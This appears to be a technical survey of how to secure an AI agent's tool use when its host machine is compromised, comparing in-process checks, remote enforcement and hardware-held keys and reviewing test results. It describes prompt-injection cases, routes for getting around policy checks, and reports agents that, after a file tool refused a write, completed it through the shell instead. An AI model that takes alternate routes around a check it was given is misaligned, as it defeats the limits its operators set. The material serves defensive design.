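# Securing an AI agent's tool use when its host is compromised: in-process checks, trusted sinks, sidecars and hardware-held keys

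## What a tool call passes through, and what a compromised host controls

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or a payment interface, to work on a task for someone. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A wrong call can move money or publish a private file, so developers place checks between the model's output and the tools. A check might refuse payments above a certain amount, or writes outside one folder. In many systems, the check runs on the agent host, which is the machine, virtual machine or container that also runs the agent's loop, the software framework around it and the local tools.

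Such a check may fail once an attacker controls the agent host. Several designs therefore move the decision or the credential to the service that receives the request, to a separate process or machine that holds the keys, or into isolated hardware. These designs are not all meant to stop the same attacker, and one that stops one attacker can be useless against another.

### One payment, step by step

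For example, a company might run an agent on a virtual machine to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent has a tool, `pay(payee, amount)`, and an API key, a secret string that the company's bank accepts as proof that a request comes from the company. The company's policy allows at most 20 payments a day, each to a known payee and for at most $500. An attacker wants $9,800 sent to its own account. Both the payee and the amount break the policy, so a check that runs and works correctly will refuse the payment.

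An ordinary call, for a $420 invoice from a known supplier, goes as follows:

1. The framework sends the conversation so far to the model, together with a description of the pay tool. The model may run on the same machine or at an outside provider.
2. The model returns text in an agreed format that names the tool and its arguments. Nothing has yet happened to any money.
3. The framework parses this text and finds the matching function. If the company has installed an in-process check, meaning code in the agent's own process that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs, the check now compares the payee, the amount and the day's count with the policy.
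4. The tool code builds a request to the bank. It reads the API key from a file, an environment variable or memory, and attaches it.
5. The host opens an encrypted connection and sends the request. Encryption begins in software on the host, so it protects the request from eavesdroppers on the network and does nothing against someone on the host itself.
6. The bank verifies the key and makes the payment. Its confirmation travels back to the framework, which adds it to the conversation and writes a log entry.

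*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which proposes an authorization service on a separate machine, describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". The effect on the world comes later, at the bank. The bank receives a well-formed request with a valid key, but nothing in the request shows whether a model proposed the payment, whether the check ran, or what the check decided.

The key is a bearer credential, so it works for whoever holds it, from any machine. Such credentials are common in agent systems. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for hardware-held agent keys that is not yet fully implemented, lists what a coding agent typically inherits from its developer's environment: a remote login key, a GitHub access token, a cloud login profile, and a publishing token for npm, the JavaScript package registry. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers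 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents find and call tools. Of these servers, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. Many of the secrets leak without a break-in. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed secrets, found 24,008 unique ones in MCP configuration files, and Ganesan puts the number still valid at 2,117.

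### Four attackers

What an attacker can do to the payment depends on how deep its foothold goes. Four levels are enough to sort the designs.

| Attacker | Controls | Can read | Can change | Can forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text attacker | Text that the model reads, such as an invoice or a web page | Only what the agent sends to a place the attacker can see | Which tool calls the model proposes, and with which arguments | Claims within the text, such as a director's approval, but no credential |
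| Process attacker | Code inside the agent's process or under the same user account | The API key, the conversation, every file the account can open | The agent's settings, its tool code and the in-process check | Tool calls that no model proposed, and log entries that the account can write |
| Host attacker | The agent host, with administrator or kernel rights | Ordinary memory and files of every account on the machine | The kernel, the firewall, the clock and all local logs | Anything that software on the host can produce, including reports on its own health |
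| Platform attacker | The hypervisor or physical machine beneath the agent host | The host's memory and disk from outside, unless encryption hides them | The host's running state, which it can also roll back to an earlier moment | The virtual devices that the host sees |

Some models resist text attackers much better than others. Kodathala ran 15 language models through eight attack scenarios drawn from a published collection of agent incidents, and refusal rates among the fully evaluated models ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model refused half of the attacks. But a text attacker who persuades the model has only reached step 2. When the model proposes paying $9,800 to a stranger, the check in step 3 still compares the payee with the list and refuses. This holds as long as the agent has no alternate path, meaning a way to achieve the same effect without going through the check,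 such as a shell from which it could contact the bank directly.

A process attacker can copy the API key and send requests from its own computer, without having to persuade the model. It can also tamper with the agent so that the agent carries out the attack. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a campaign of at least 19 malicious packages. One component added a rogue tool server to the configuration of several popular coding assistants. The tools on that server carried hidden instructions to collect login keys and cloud credentials, so the process attacker had become a text attacker as well.

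The operating system's division between ordinary and administrator accounts separates the process attacker from the host attacker, and it sometimes limits the damage. In October 2026 someone published a tampered build of the Claude Code extension for code editors. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the build authorized the attacker's own key for remote login as the affected user. Cursor, the editor company whose marketplace carried the build for about 11 hours, said at most 5,000 users were affected. Logging in required a running remote-login service, so the backdoor worked on machines where that service was already on. According to Cursor, the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn it on for most Mac and Windows machines.

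An attacker who controls the host has administrator rights. Moving the check into another process or user account on the same machine no longer helps, because the attacker also controls the kernel that keeps accounts apart. The attacker still cannot control software on other machines, including the bank's, without breaking into those machines too. Nor can the attacker extract keys from a security chip that never releases them, although the attacker may still be able to make the chip use them.

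The platform attacker, such as a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder who has broken out of a neighbouring virtual machine, operates at a still lower level. Hardening the guest operating system does little against this attacker, who could let the agent make its 20 payments and then restore the machine to that morning's saved state, which would reset a locally stored payment counter to zero. A confidential VM is designed to counter this attacker by having the processor protect the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

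### The meanings of "compromised host"

The literature uses this phrase for several of these levels. Kodathala's paper marks the whole agent host as untrusted and claims that a compromised host holds no long-lived credentials. Its stated adversary, though, places text in the model's context, replays captured messages, and tries to hijack sessions and forge signatures without the key, but does not run code on the host. None of the attacks succeeded against any of the 15 models with the gateway in place, but that result applies only to text attackers. The design also requires the agent's software to attach the identifier of the user's latest verified message to every tool call. That identifier passes through the agent host, so an attacker who controls the host could presumably read it and attach it to their own calls while it remained valid.

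Ganesan's paper is more explicit and covers two levels of compromise. On a developer's laptop, its "same-host compromise" means malicious code with the same user privileges as the agent, such as the install script of a tampered package. This is a process attacker. The paper excludes administrators and kernel-level attackers on developer machines from its scope. In the cloud, it considers an adversary who controls the machine's entire software image but not the confidential-computing hardware. This is close to a host attacker who was present from the first boot.

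From here on, a host attacker is someone who has administrator or kernel control of the agent host but has not compromised the platform beneath it or the machines around it. A host is fully compromised when a host attacker controls it. Results from a paper that defends against a weaker attacker apply only to that attacker.

### Host compromise in practice

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with about 6 million weekly installs. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account, traces the attack to a flaw in the project's automated workflows that let the attackers steal its npm publishing token. The malicious versions stayed available for four hours. When a user installed one, a script searched the user's machine for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository.

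Counts of the damage differ, and the exact totals remain uncertain. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories, about half of them still valid at the time of the analysis. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counted users rather than repositories and found over 1,700 with leaked secrets. More than a day after GitHub had taken the leaked data down, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. The attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which exposed more secrets. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found 82,901 further secrets in them.

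The Nx malware also prompted AI tools on the victims' machines to find interesting files. Wiz estimates that roughly half of the victims had such a tool installed (GitGuardian's figure is 33%), and that the tools yielded stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Some tools refused the request, and others hit configuration errors. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files taken this way, so the ordinary script, which read tokens and environment variables, caused most of the harm.

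Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared the following month, spread by itself. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports over 500 compromised packages. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had stolen, and published infected versions of that developer's packages. It returned in November and December 2025 and again in May 2026, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), and its source code became public in the days around the May attack. ITPro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that a later variant, ChainDrop, reached 444 packages with more than two billion combined monthly downloads. The credentials at risk included tokens for the payment service Stripe, which are similar to the bank key in the example.

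Sandboxing the agent may not keep such code away from the credentials. In October 2026 researchers found Shai-Hulud code in a release of the development kit for Tensorlake, a platform that runs AI agents in isolated environments. They detected it about 11 minutes after publication. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the malware ran when a developer installed the kit, directly on the workstation or server, outside the isolation Tensorlake provides for agents.

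Most of this malware ran with the rights of the user who installed it, so these attackers were process attackers. They had little reason to seek more access, since the user's account could already read the files that held the secrets. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that attackers get code onto the machines where agents run, but weaker evidence that they gain full control of the host. If a company runs its agent under an administrator account, or lets the agent's account run administrator commands without a password, a process attacker is also a host attacker.

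### Four separate properties

A design can be "meaningfully secure" against such an attacker in any of four senses, and most mechanisms provide only some of them.

- The credential stays secret. The attacker never gets a copy of the bank key, and so cannot use it from elsewhere or after the company has cleaned the machine.
- Authority stays bounded. Whatever the host sends, the payments that the bank actually makes stay within limits that the attacker cannot alter.
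- The executed effect is the authorized one. Each payment matches one that somebody entitled to approve it did approve, with the same payee and the same amount, and happens once.
- The record stays intact. The company can later establish which requests the host sent and what the bank did with them, and any gap or alteration is visible.

A separate machine that holds the key but forwards every request keeps the key secret but doesn't limit what a compromised host can do with it. If the bank itself enforces the $500 limit and the payee list, those limits hold even after the attacker has copied the key. The attacker could still send $450 to a listed supplier to whom the company owes nothing, which would be within the limits but unauthorized. An accurate log on another machine would let the company see afterwards what happened, but wouldn't prevent it.

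Recent attacks have broken these properties separately. In the May 2026 wave of Shai-Hulud, according to Akamai, attackers planted code that a project's legitimate release process later picked up. They then took short-lived tokens from the build machine's memory and exchanged them for publishing rights, so they didn't need a stolen npm token to start. The resulting packages passed a provenance check, which is supposed to confirm where a package came from. The evidence of origin was valid, although no maintainer had intended the release.

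Another campaign, in November 2026, targeted both the limits on authority and the record. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that someone with stolen GitHub credentials used 4,837 accounts to probe 61,764 repositories, and that malicious code ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800 of them. The code also changed access rules in victims' cloud accounts so that the intruder could still get in after a company replaced every secret. Within a minute of planting the code, the attacker removed it and deleted the workflow run and its logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the run history.

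That skipped number illustrates the distinction Ganesan makes, in describing his own design, between tamper-proof and tamper-evident records. An administrator on the host can stop the component that writes the records, but others can prove that there is a gap, because each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before and outside services hold copies of the latest fingerprint. A recorder on the host can offer at most this weaker, tamper-evident guarantee against an attacker who controls the host.

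### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging checks of this kind since Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the United States Air Force on a similar problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be a hostile programmer. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

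- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two conditions hold.

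Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the operating system switched this confinement off while it worked on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the check would not have met the conditions either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

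The second condition is better known today as complete mediation, the name used in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, which is hard to do in an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that conventional systems have layers, from hardware through the kernel to the network, each a natural place for enforcement, while an agent goes almost directly from a natural-language request to a tool call. Enforcing policy only at the tool-call layer can leave gaps.

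The third condition leads to the idea of a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. If the company only instructs the model never to pay more than $500, the model is part of that base. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model's behaviour is probabilistic, so an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate monitor gets wrong. An in-process check removes the model from the base for that rule, but the framework, every package the agent's process loads and the kernel remain. The check fails if a host attacker controls any of them, even if its own code is short and correct. If the bank enforces the limit, the bank's systems replace the agent host in the base.

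A security guarantee is lost if any part of the trusted computing base it depends on falls within the compromise domain, meaning everything an attacker controls after one successful break-in. Anderson's study already described the same weakness in networks, where one computer accepted messages from another "on the questionable basis that the other computer has a high security reliability". A bank that pays out on a valid API key alone accepts the agent host's requests on much the same basis.

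## What an in-process check can and cannot enforce

In the payment example, the company's check is a single step between the model's text and the code that attaches the API key. That step has several parts, which are easiest to see in a carefully built checker. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for agents and a checker with a core written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs about the code. In its main example, an agent has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, and may try only once. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. They require the message body to come from a tool called Sanitize, which picks out the public fields, and Alice's address to come from one designated directory lookup.

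### From proposed call to running tool

1. Interception: the agent proposes `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`. The framework hands the call to the checking code instead of the mail tool.
2. Parsing: `s` and `a` are handles, meaning names for stored results that the agent can refer to but not edit. Python code translates them and passes the call to the Lean core, which looks up the values itself. The agent therefore can't submit the private report under the summary's name.
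3. Evaluation: the core checks the sensitivity of the content, the origin of the body, the recipient's address and the number of attempts left.
4. Invocation or refusal: if everything passes, the core first deducts the attempt, and then Python calls the mail tool. A failed delivery still uses up the attempt. If any test fails, the mail tool never receives the call.

Each part of an in-process check can fail without an attacker on the host. Interception happens only if someone has set it up. Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as a library that adds its checks "in the same process" as the agent. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if the developer forgets to load a policy, the toolkit allows every action while the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected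 name escapes rules that match on names. A strict mode addresses both problems by refusing any action that no rule allows. Agenra depends on the framework to respect a refusal, because some frameworks could log the error and call the tool anyway.

A call like `pay(payee, amount)` is much easier to parse than a shell command. *Tether* (2026), which proposes a monitor for terminal agents, points out that existing monitors assume structured calls with known meanings. A monitor can't safely run an unclear command to find out what it does, because the command may change the machine or leak data before the monitor can block it.

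Evaluating a policy becomes difficult when it limits how many times an agent can do something. Suppose a policy lists one permission to delete file B, then one to delete file A, and the checker always uses the first permission that fits. A developer widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, and the later deletion of B fails. The agent can also now delete A twice. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a tool that looks for such effects before a new policy goes live. They wrote 51 policy changes to test it, and it certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two breaks no workflow but lets the agent send it twice.

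### Results against text attackers

A check inside the agent's process can track where each piece of text came from, which the bank cannot do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses this information. It gives all data an integrity label, for whether an attacker might have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, for who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. Microsoft includes an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework as middleware, code that the framework runs around every tool call.

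Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report containing an instruction to read `.env`, a file of secrets, and post its contents as a comment. The model may obey and read the file. But the contents are labelled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment. The framework also refuses to run `write_file`, which Microsoft calls a "privileged sink", while untrusted text is in the conversation. This sink is a function inside the agent's process. The labels never reach the disk or remote service behind it, which would carry out the same write for any program with the right access.

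The result depends on correct labels. By default, the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Untrusted is a cautious default for integrity, but if a developer forgets to label a tool that returns passwords, the framework treats the passwords as public and would let the agent pass them to the comment tool.

Microsoft gives no measurements for the middleware. Costa and colleagues tested the research version, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in the suite. When they switched the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design they tried, including FIDES. With GPT-4o and the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent loop.

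Agenra's tests with live models were smaller. Under a fixed set of attacks and with no guard, the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and the model Hermes sent it in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, as did a simpler hand-written guard. These trials ran before Agenra had the rule about the body's origin. A replay of the recorded calls showed that the old policy would have accepted five messages whose body came from the wrong source, despite the proofs about the core, which did not protect against a missing rule. The hand-written guard accepted no such messages, and the new rule rejects all five.

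*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tests whether the location of the check matters. Liu's design, HCP, keeps permissions, data handles and approvals in the memory of one process. Before each call, it determines which resource the tool will actually access, regardless of what the caller claims, and looks for a permission that matches the caller, operation and resource. Human approval can't replace a missing permission. Liu also built a separate gateway and service that apply the same rules, and tested both designs and weaker ones on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate workflows.

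| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 18) | Completed workflows (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 | 25 |
| Connection controls, operator approves every prompt | 11 | 24 |
| Connection controls, operator declines high-risk prompts | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service with HCP's rules | 0 | 25 |

Liu wrote the cases around the same properties that the last two designs enforce, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that both work as specified. His tests with live models give some independent support, but few attacks reached the checks. The planted text reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attack. Without a check, deepseek-v4-pro carried out four attacks, including a transfer of money to the attacker. HCP blocked all three malicious calls the model made under it, and the gateway blocked all seven made under it.

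These checks add little delay. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy on a real tool server, while gpt-6.1-sol typically took 4.6 seconds per request. HCP had a larger effect on task completion. In a follow-up with three other models and no attacks, the agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without a check and 59 of 67 under HCP. Liu had derived the permissions from each task's reference solution, so HCP could refuse an agent that departed from that solution.

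Neither design stopped an agent from reading a secret it was permitted to read and then sending it as ordinary text to a permitted destination. A stricter rule that blocked all outside messages after a sensitive read stopped this leak but also blocked unrelated messages. Letting the agent pass the secret on only as a handle worked better, unless the agent already knew the text from somewhere else.

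HCP and the gateway made the same decisions in all the scripted cases. Liu concludes that the protection comes from the rules and not from a centralized design. That conclusion is convincing for attackers who supply text, choose arguments or replay old approvals. But his threat model excludes attackers who can run code in the checker's own process, and against them the location of the check matters a great deal.

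### Why a host attacker can ignore the verdict

Agenra uses "process-local Python object identity" to prevent the agent from changing the policy. Only code that holds a particular Python object can install rules or issue approvals. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that this "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". Other code in the same process could search memory for the object or replace the function that calls the mail tool. HCP has a similar weakness because it passes a runtime object to the code that connects each tool. Liu acknowledges that malicious code there could use the object to call internal functions or change shared data.

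A text attacker can sometimes reach the checker too. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an attack on the code editor VS Code in which text planted in a source file made the agent change a setting and then run a command that the check would otherwise have refused. The editor now asks the user before the agent edits such settings. The guarantees in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) hold only if the policy does not let the agent modify the policy itself or the state of the process. An agent with an unrestricted shell would violate that condition, because a text attacker who can steer the shell can run code and thereby becomes a process attacker.

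Protecting an in-process check from tampering doesn't stop a host attacker from bypassing it. On an honest host, a request takes effect only if both the check and the service's own test accept it. But the service tests only what it receives, and nothing in the request depends on whether the check ran. An attacker who has the credential that the service requires can therefore build the same message the tool code would have built and send it without running the check. Any request that passes the service's test can then take effect, as if the company had never installed the check. The bank in the example tests only the key, so it accepts a $9,800 payment to a stranger.

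Adding an approval stamp from the check doesn't change the result if the host can produce the stamp, because the secret that creates it is also on the host and is effectively part of *k*. The argument also applies to a process attacker whenever the agent's account can read *k*, which it usually can.

### The three ways out

An attacker who controls the host can bypass an in-process check if the attacker has the credential, the service requires nothing else, and the host can reach the service. A design that prevents this must make at least one of those conditions false.

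- The credential is not on the host. Another component holds *k* and makes the payment when the host asks. But if that component pays whatever the host requests, the attacker simply sends *r* to it instead of the bank. The same argument then applies one step further along, so the component has to test the request itself.
- The service requires something besides the credential that the host can't produce. This could be an approval that someone signed on another device, or compliance with a limit that the bank keeps in its own records.
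- The host has no route to the service. A firewall on the host won't do, since a host attacker can change it, so the block has to be on the network outside. It also has to prevent the attacker from copying *k* elsewhere and paying from another computer, unless the bank accepts *k* only from certain machines.

Each of these relies on something outside the compromise domain, where the host attacker has no control. A security chip inside the same computer counts if administrator rights don't give access to its keys, although a chip that signs every request has the same problem as a component that pays every request. An outside component is therefore necessary against a host attacker, but it may not be sufficient.

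Moving only the policy off the host is not one of the three. AI Agent Assembly, an open-source project, distinguishes an agent steered by malicious text from one that someone has modified, and keeps its policy on a gateway where the agent's software can't change it. This protects the policy, but if the agent still held the bank key and could reach the bank, an attacker on the host could bypass the gateway. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which applies Anderson's conditions to agents, argues more generally that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers.

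The argument concerns effects at a remote service. If the effect is on the host itself, such as deleting a local file, the host's kernel takes the place of the service, and an attacker who controls the host already controls the kernel. The company's only protection is to keep a copy of the file somewhere else.

### Hardening the check on the host

Developers have several ways to make an in-process check harder to get around, and some of them are worthwhile against weaker attackers.

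A developer can hide the key within the program and have the check verify a fingerprint of its own code before releasing the key. This slows down a process attacker whose script only searches well-known files and environment variables, which is how the Nx malware found most of its secrets. It won't stop an attacker who studies the program, because a usable key must be in memory when the tool code adds it to the request. The attacker can read the key then and send the payment from another program, leaving the check and its fingerprint unchanged. Having the bank ask for the fingerprint doesn't help either, even with a new challenge each time, because the attacker can compute the right answers from an unmodified copy of the program.

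Isolating memory within the process gives stronger protection. Some Intel processors support memory protection keys. The kernel tags each page of a program's memory with one of 16 numbers, and a processor register determines which numbers the running code may access. The API key could sit in pages that are readable only while the check runs. This stops many bugs that leak memory from elsewhere in the process. Containing a malicious package takes further restrictions, because ordinary code can change the register with a single instruction and may be able to ask the kernel to read the pages for it. If those restrictions hold, the package has to go through the check, so the policy binds this kind of process attacker. A host attacker can still get around the policy, because they control the kernel and can read every page.

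Another option is a separate process, which would need to hold the key and send the request itself. Agenra's Lean core already runs in a separate process, but the Python process controls when the core is called and calls the tool afterwards, so an attacker inside the Python process can skip the core. Even if the separate process holds the key and sends the request, running both processes under the same user account only slows a process attacker and doesn't reliably stop one. An attacker in one process can usually read the other's files or replace its program, and on some systems can read its memory through the debugging interface. Running the separate process under a different user account stops a process attacker from taking the key, as long as the attacker can't gain administrator rights.

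Enforcement can also move into the operating system or an isolation layer, but the same limit applies. *Agent-Warden* (2026) observes an agent's processes and files from the Linux kernel and treats the agent framework as untrusted, but assumes that no attacker has kernel privileges. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, out of the agent's reach, but assumes that the attacker can only supply content and that the host is trustworthy.

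Short-lived tokens reduce what process and host attackers can do after they lose access, but do little to restrict them before that. Microsoft recommends them because its toolkit doesn't track the credentials an agent holds, so an agent that received an email token for one task may still have it when someone compromises the agent during the next. If the token expires after 15 minutes, a stolen copy works for at most 15 minutes. This would have helped after the Nx attack, when most of the stolen GitHub tokens kept working for more than a day. But an attacker who is still on the host can get new tokens the same way the agent does, and a script can send a payment in seconds.

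A token that the bank accepts only for a $420 payment to one supplier restricts an attacker who controls the host, provided the attacker can't use the host to obtain tokens for any payment they choose. The bank enforces this limit, so it holds even if the check on the host fails.

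## Alternate paths and how far they can be closed

A check can refuse only the calls that reach it. If the agent has a command shell on the machine that stores the bank key, the shell is an alternate path around the check on the pay tool, and a text attacker can persuade the model to use it.

### What closure requires

For an effect *e*, such as a payment from the company's account, let *P(e)* be the set of all routes by which the agent host can bring it about. Let *M* be the set of routes on which a check runs first and can refuse. A claim that the check prevents unauthorized payments holds only if

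*P(e)* ⊆ *M*

which means that every route to the payment is also a route with a check on it. This state is path closure. A developer can work towards it by adding checks, which enlarges *M*, or by removing routes, which shrinks *P(e)*.

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same condition, calling an action closed if every available path to an equivalent effect either goes through authorization or fails. Covering every equivalent path is demanding because the bank treats a valid request from a shell command like one from the pay tool. *Metis* (2026), which proposes a checking layer for agents that operate software, makes the same point about Claude Code's permission system, where tools with different checks can produce the same effect. A developer therefore needs to know which routes to an effect a check covers, and a list of covered tools doesn't show that.

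Partial coverage gives some protection against accidents. If *q*ᵢ is the share of the agent's payments that travel by route *i*, and a payment is equally likely to be a mistake on any route, then the share of mistakes that go through the check is the sum of *q*ᵢ over the routes in *M*. A check on routes that carry 80% of the payments will catch roughly 80% of the accidental payments that break the policy.

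An attacker who chooses the route doesn't follow these shares. If one usable route lies outside *M*, the attacker can send every payment that way, past the check. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% may make the open route harder to find, but it doesn't limit what the attacker can do after finding it.

### Five routes to one payment

Suppose the company looks for every way its agent host could cause a payment and finds five. The agent has the payment tool and a shell. The host has a browser in which an employee once logged in to the bank's website. The agent can edit a code repository whose build job, a script that runs automatically on another company's servers, makes a monthly payout with its own bank key. It can also message a second agent that pays refunds. The company can close these routes against a text attacker one at a time.

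1. The payment tool already has a check. The company still has to make sure that automatic retries and background workers go through it too, since *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving agent actions quickly, counts both among the routes that a deployment must cover.
2. From the shell, the agent can read the key and write its own request to the bank. Moving the key to a place that the agent's account can't read closes this route, because the bank refuses requests without a key. Blocking the shell's connections to the bank is weaker on its own, since the agent could still read the key and send it to someone else.
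3. The bank's website accepts the browser's login session in place of the API key, so the second step leaves this route open. The company can give the agent a fresh browser profile with no bank login. It could also block the website's network address, but if the website and the payment interface share an address, such a rule would block both or neither.
4. With the build job, the agent edits the script and the build service later runs it with the service's own key. Network rules on the agent host don't catch this payment, because it never leaves from that host. The company has to require another person's approval for changes to the script. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats changes to build and release scripts as effects that need authorization in their own right. The attackers behind the May 2026 wave of Shai-Hulud exploited a similar route when they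 planted code that a project's release process later picked up.
5. The second agent is entitled to make payments and might make one because the first agent asked. Security researchers call a component in this position a confused deputy, since it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Its payments need to pass the same check, and both agents have to share one daily count. With separate counts, the limit of 20 payments becomes 40.

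The company has closed the five routes it knows about, but *P(e)* also contains any it missed. It can compare its list with the general inventory in *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026). *guardscope* lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can become an action, and eight arrangements of checks, from none to enforcement in the operating system's kernel. It classifies each combination by whether the arrangement checks the path, misses it, or blocks it by other means. For example, a gateway in front of the tool servers checks only the calls addressed to those servers, so a direct network connection bypasses it unless something else blocks such connections.

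Five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement that stops short of the kernel:

- file or network operations that a tool's own code performs directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler, which runs them later
- processes that continue after the tool call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

Most of these results come from analysis of the designs. The test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the results for those matched the predictions. Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and offer no proof that it is complete.

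A company can also test for closure without a full list. *ZeroGate* recommends calling the destination directly with the agent's actual credentials, then switching the gate off and checking that no other worker can still carry out the protected operation. If a payment goes through while the gate is off, at least one route lies outside *M*. Running the gate in observation mode, where it records what it would have decided, can reveal missing routes but can't show that the gate prevents anything.

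### What closure tests have found

Li and colleagues ran the largest set of closure tests in this literature. Their system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's written instructions into requirements that software outside the agent enforces. For each type of action, they mapped the tools, wrappers, subprocesses and file stores the agent could reach, then tried to bypass the authorization step.

| Type of test | Cases | Bypasses |
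|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed requests | 220 | 0 |
| Approval tokens with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
| Expired approval tokens | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate paths | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback paths | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocesses | 132 | 4 |
| Total | 1,628 | 11 |

The step never accepted a malformed request or a bad token. All the failures came from the tests in the other half of the table, which looked for ways around the step. An attacker who knows one of the 11 bypasses may be able to use it every time, so the 0.7% bypass rate may understate the risk.

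Li and colleagues responded by excluding from their claim every route with an unresolved bypass, which left 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements in their main benchmark with a guarantee of prevention. For the other 140, SpecHarness runs the action in isolation and then examines the result. This works for a report or a spreadsheet, which the system can reject before anyone uses it, but not for a payment, which has already left the account by then. The guarantee also excludes undeclared outside channels and compromised trusted components. The project set out to make agents follow instructions reliably, so its results apply to a cooperative host.

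Even a developer who controls the whole operating system can leave gaps. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a tool-call checker into the kernel of an operating system written for agents. Son claimed complete mediation of 123 paths in an earlier version of the paper, but counts 59 paths in the revised version. Sandboxed agents can reach 38 of them, and the kernel checks all those with side effects. The other 21 are system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. Six of these reach protected resources without a check, which Son lists as work still to do.

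Commercial coding agents have wider gaps. *Ring-0 by Default* tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model to show what each product blocks regardless of the model's decisions. In others, all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, with five repeats per test.

The products check individual tools, not the process as a whole. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are about to contact. Codex CLI has no such tool. A scripted shell command reached an internal host under all three products. When the real model made the decisions, the agent in Codex CLI contacted that host in all five runs, and the agent in Gemini CLI did so once. The agent in Claude Code never tried. The paper attributes this to the model's choice, since the product would not have stopped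 it.

A similar test with files involved no attacker. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's workspace, even in the product's most permissive mode. Given a task that involved such a write, the agent completed it through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The 80% estimate for accidents is therefore optimistic for agents like this one, which may try another route when one is refused.

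Several other results bear on the payment example:

- In every product, a process could read the environment variables of another process under the same user account, including API keys. This is the shell route to the bank key.
- Sub-agents could write outside the workspace exactly when their parent could, in 45 of 45 runs, so delegating a task doesn't reduce the authority behind it.
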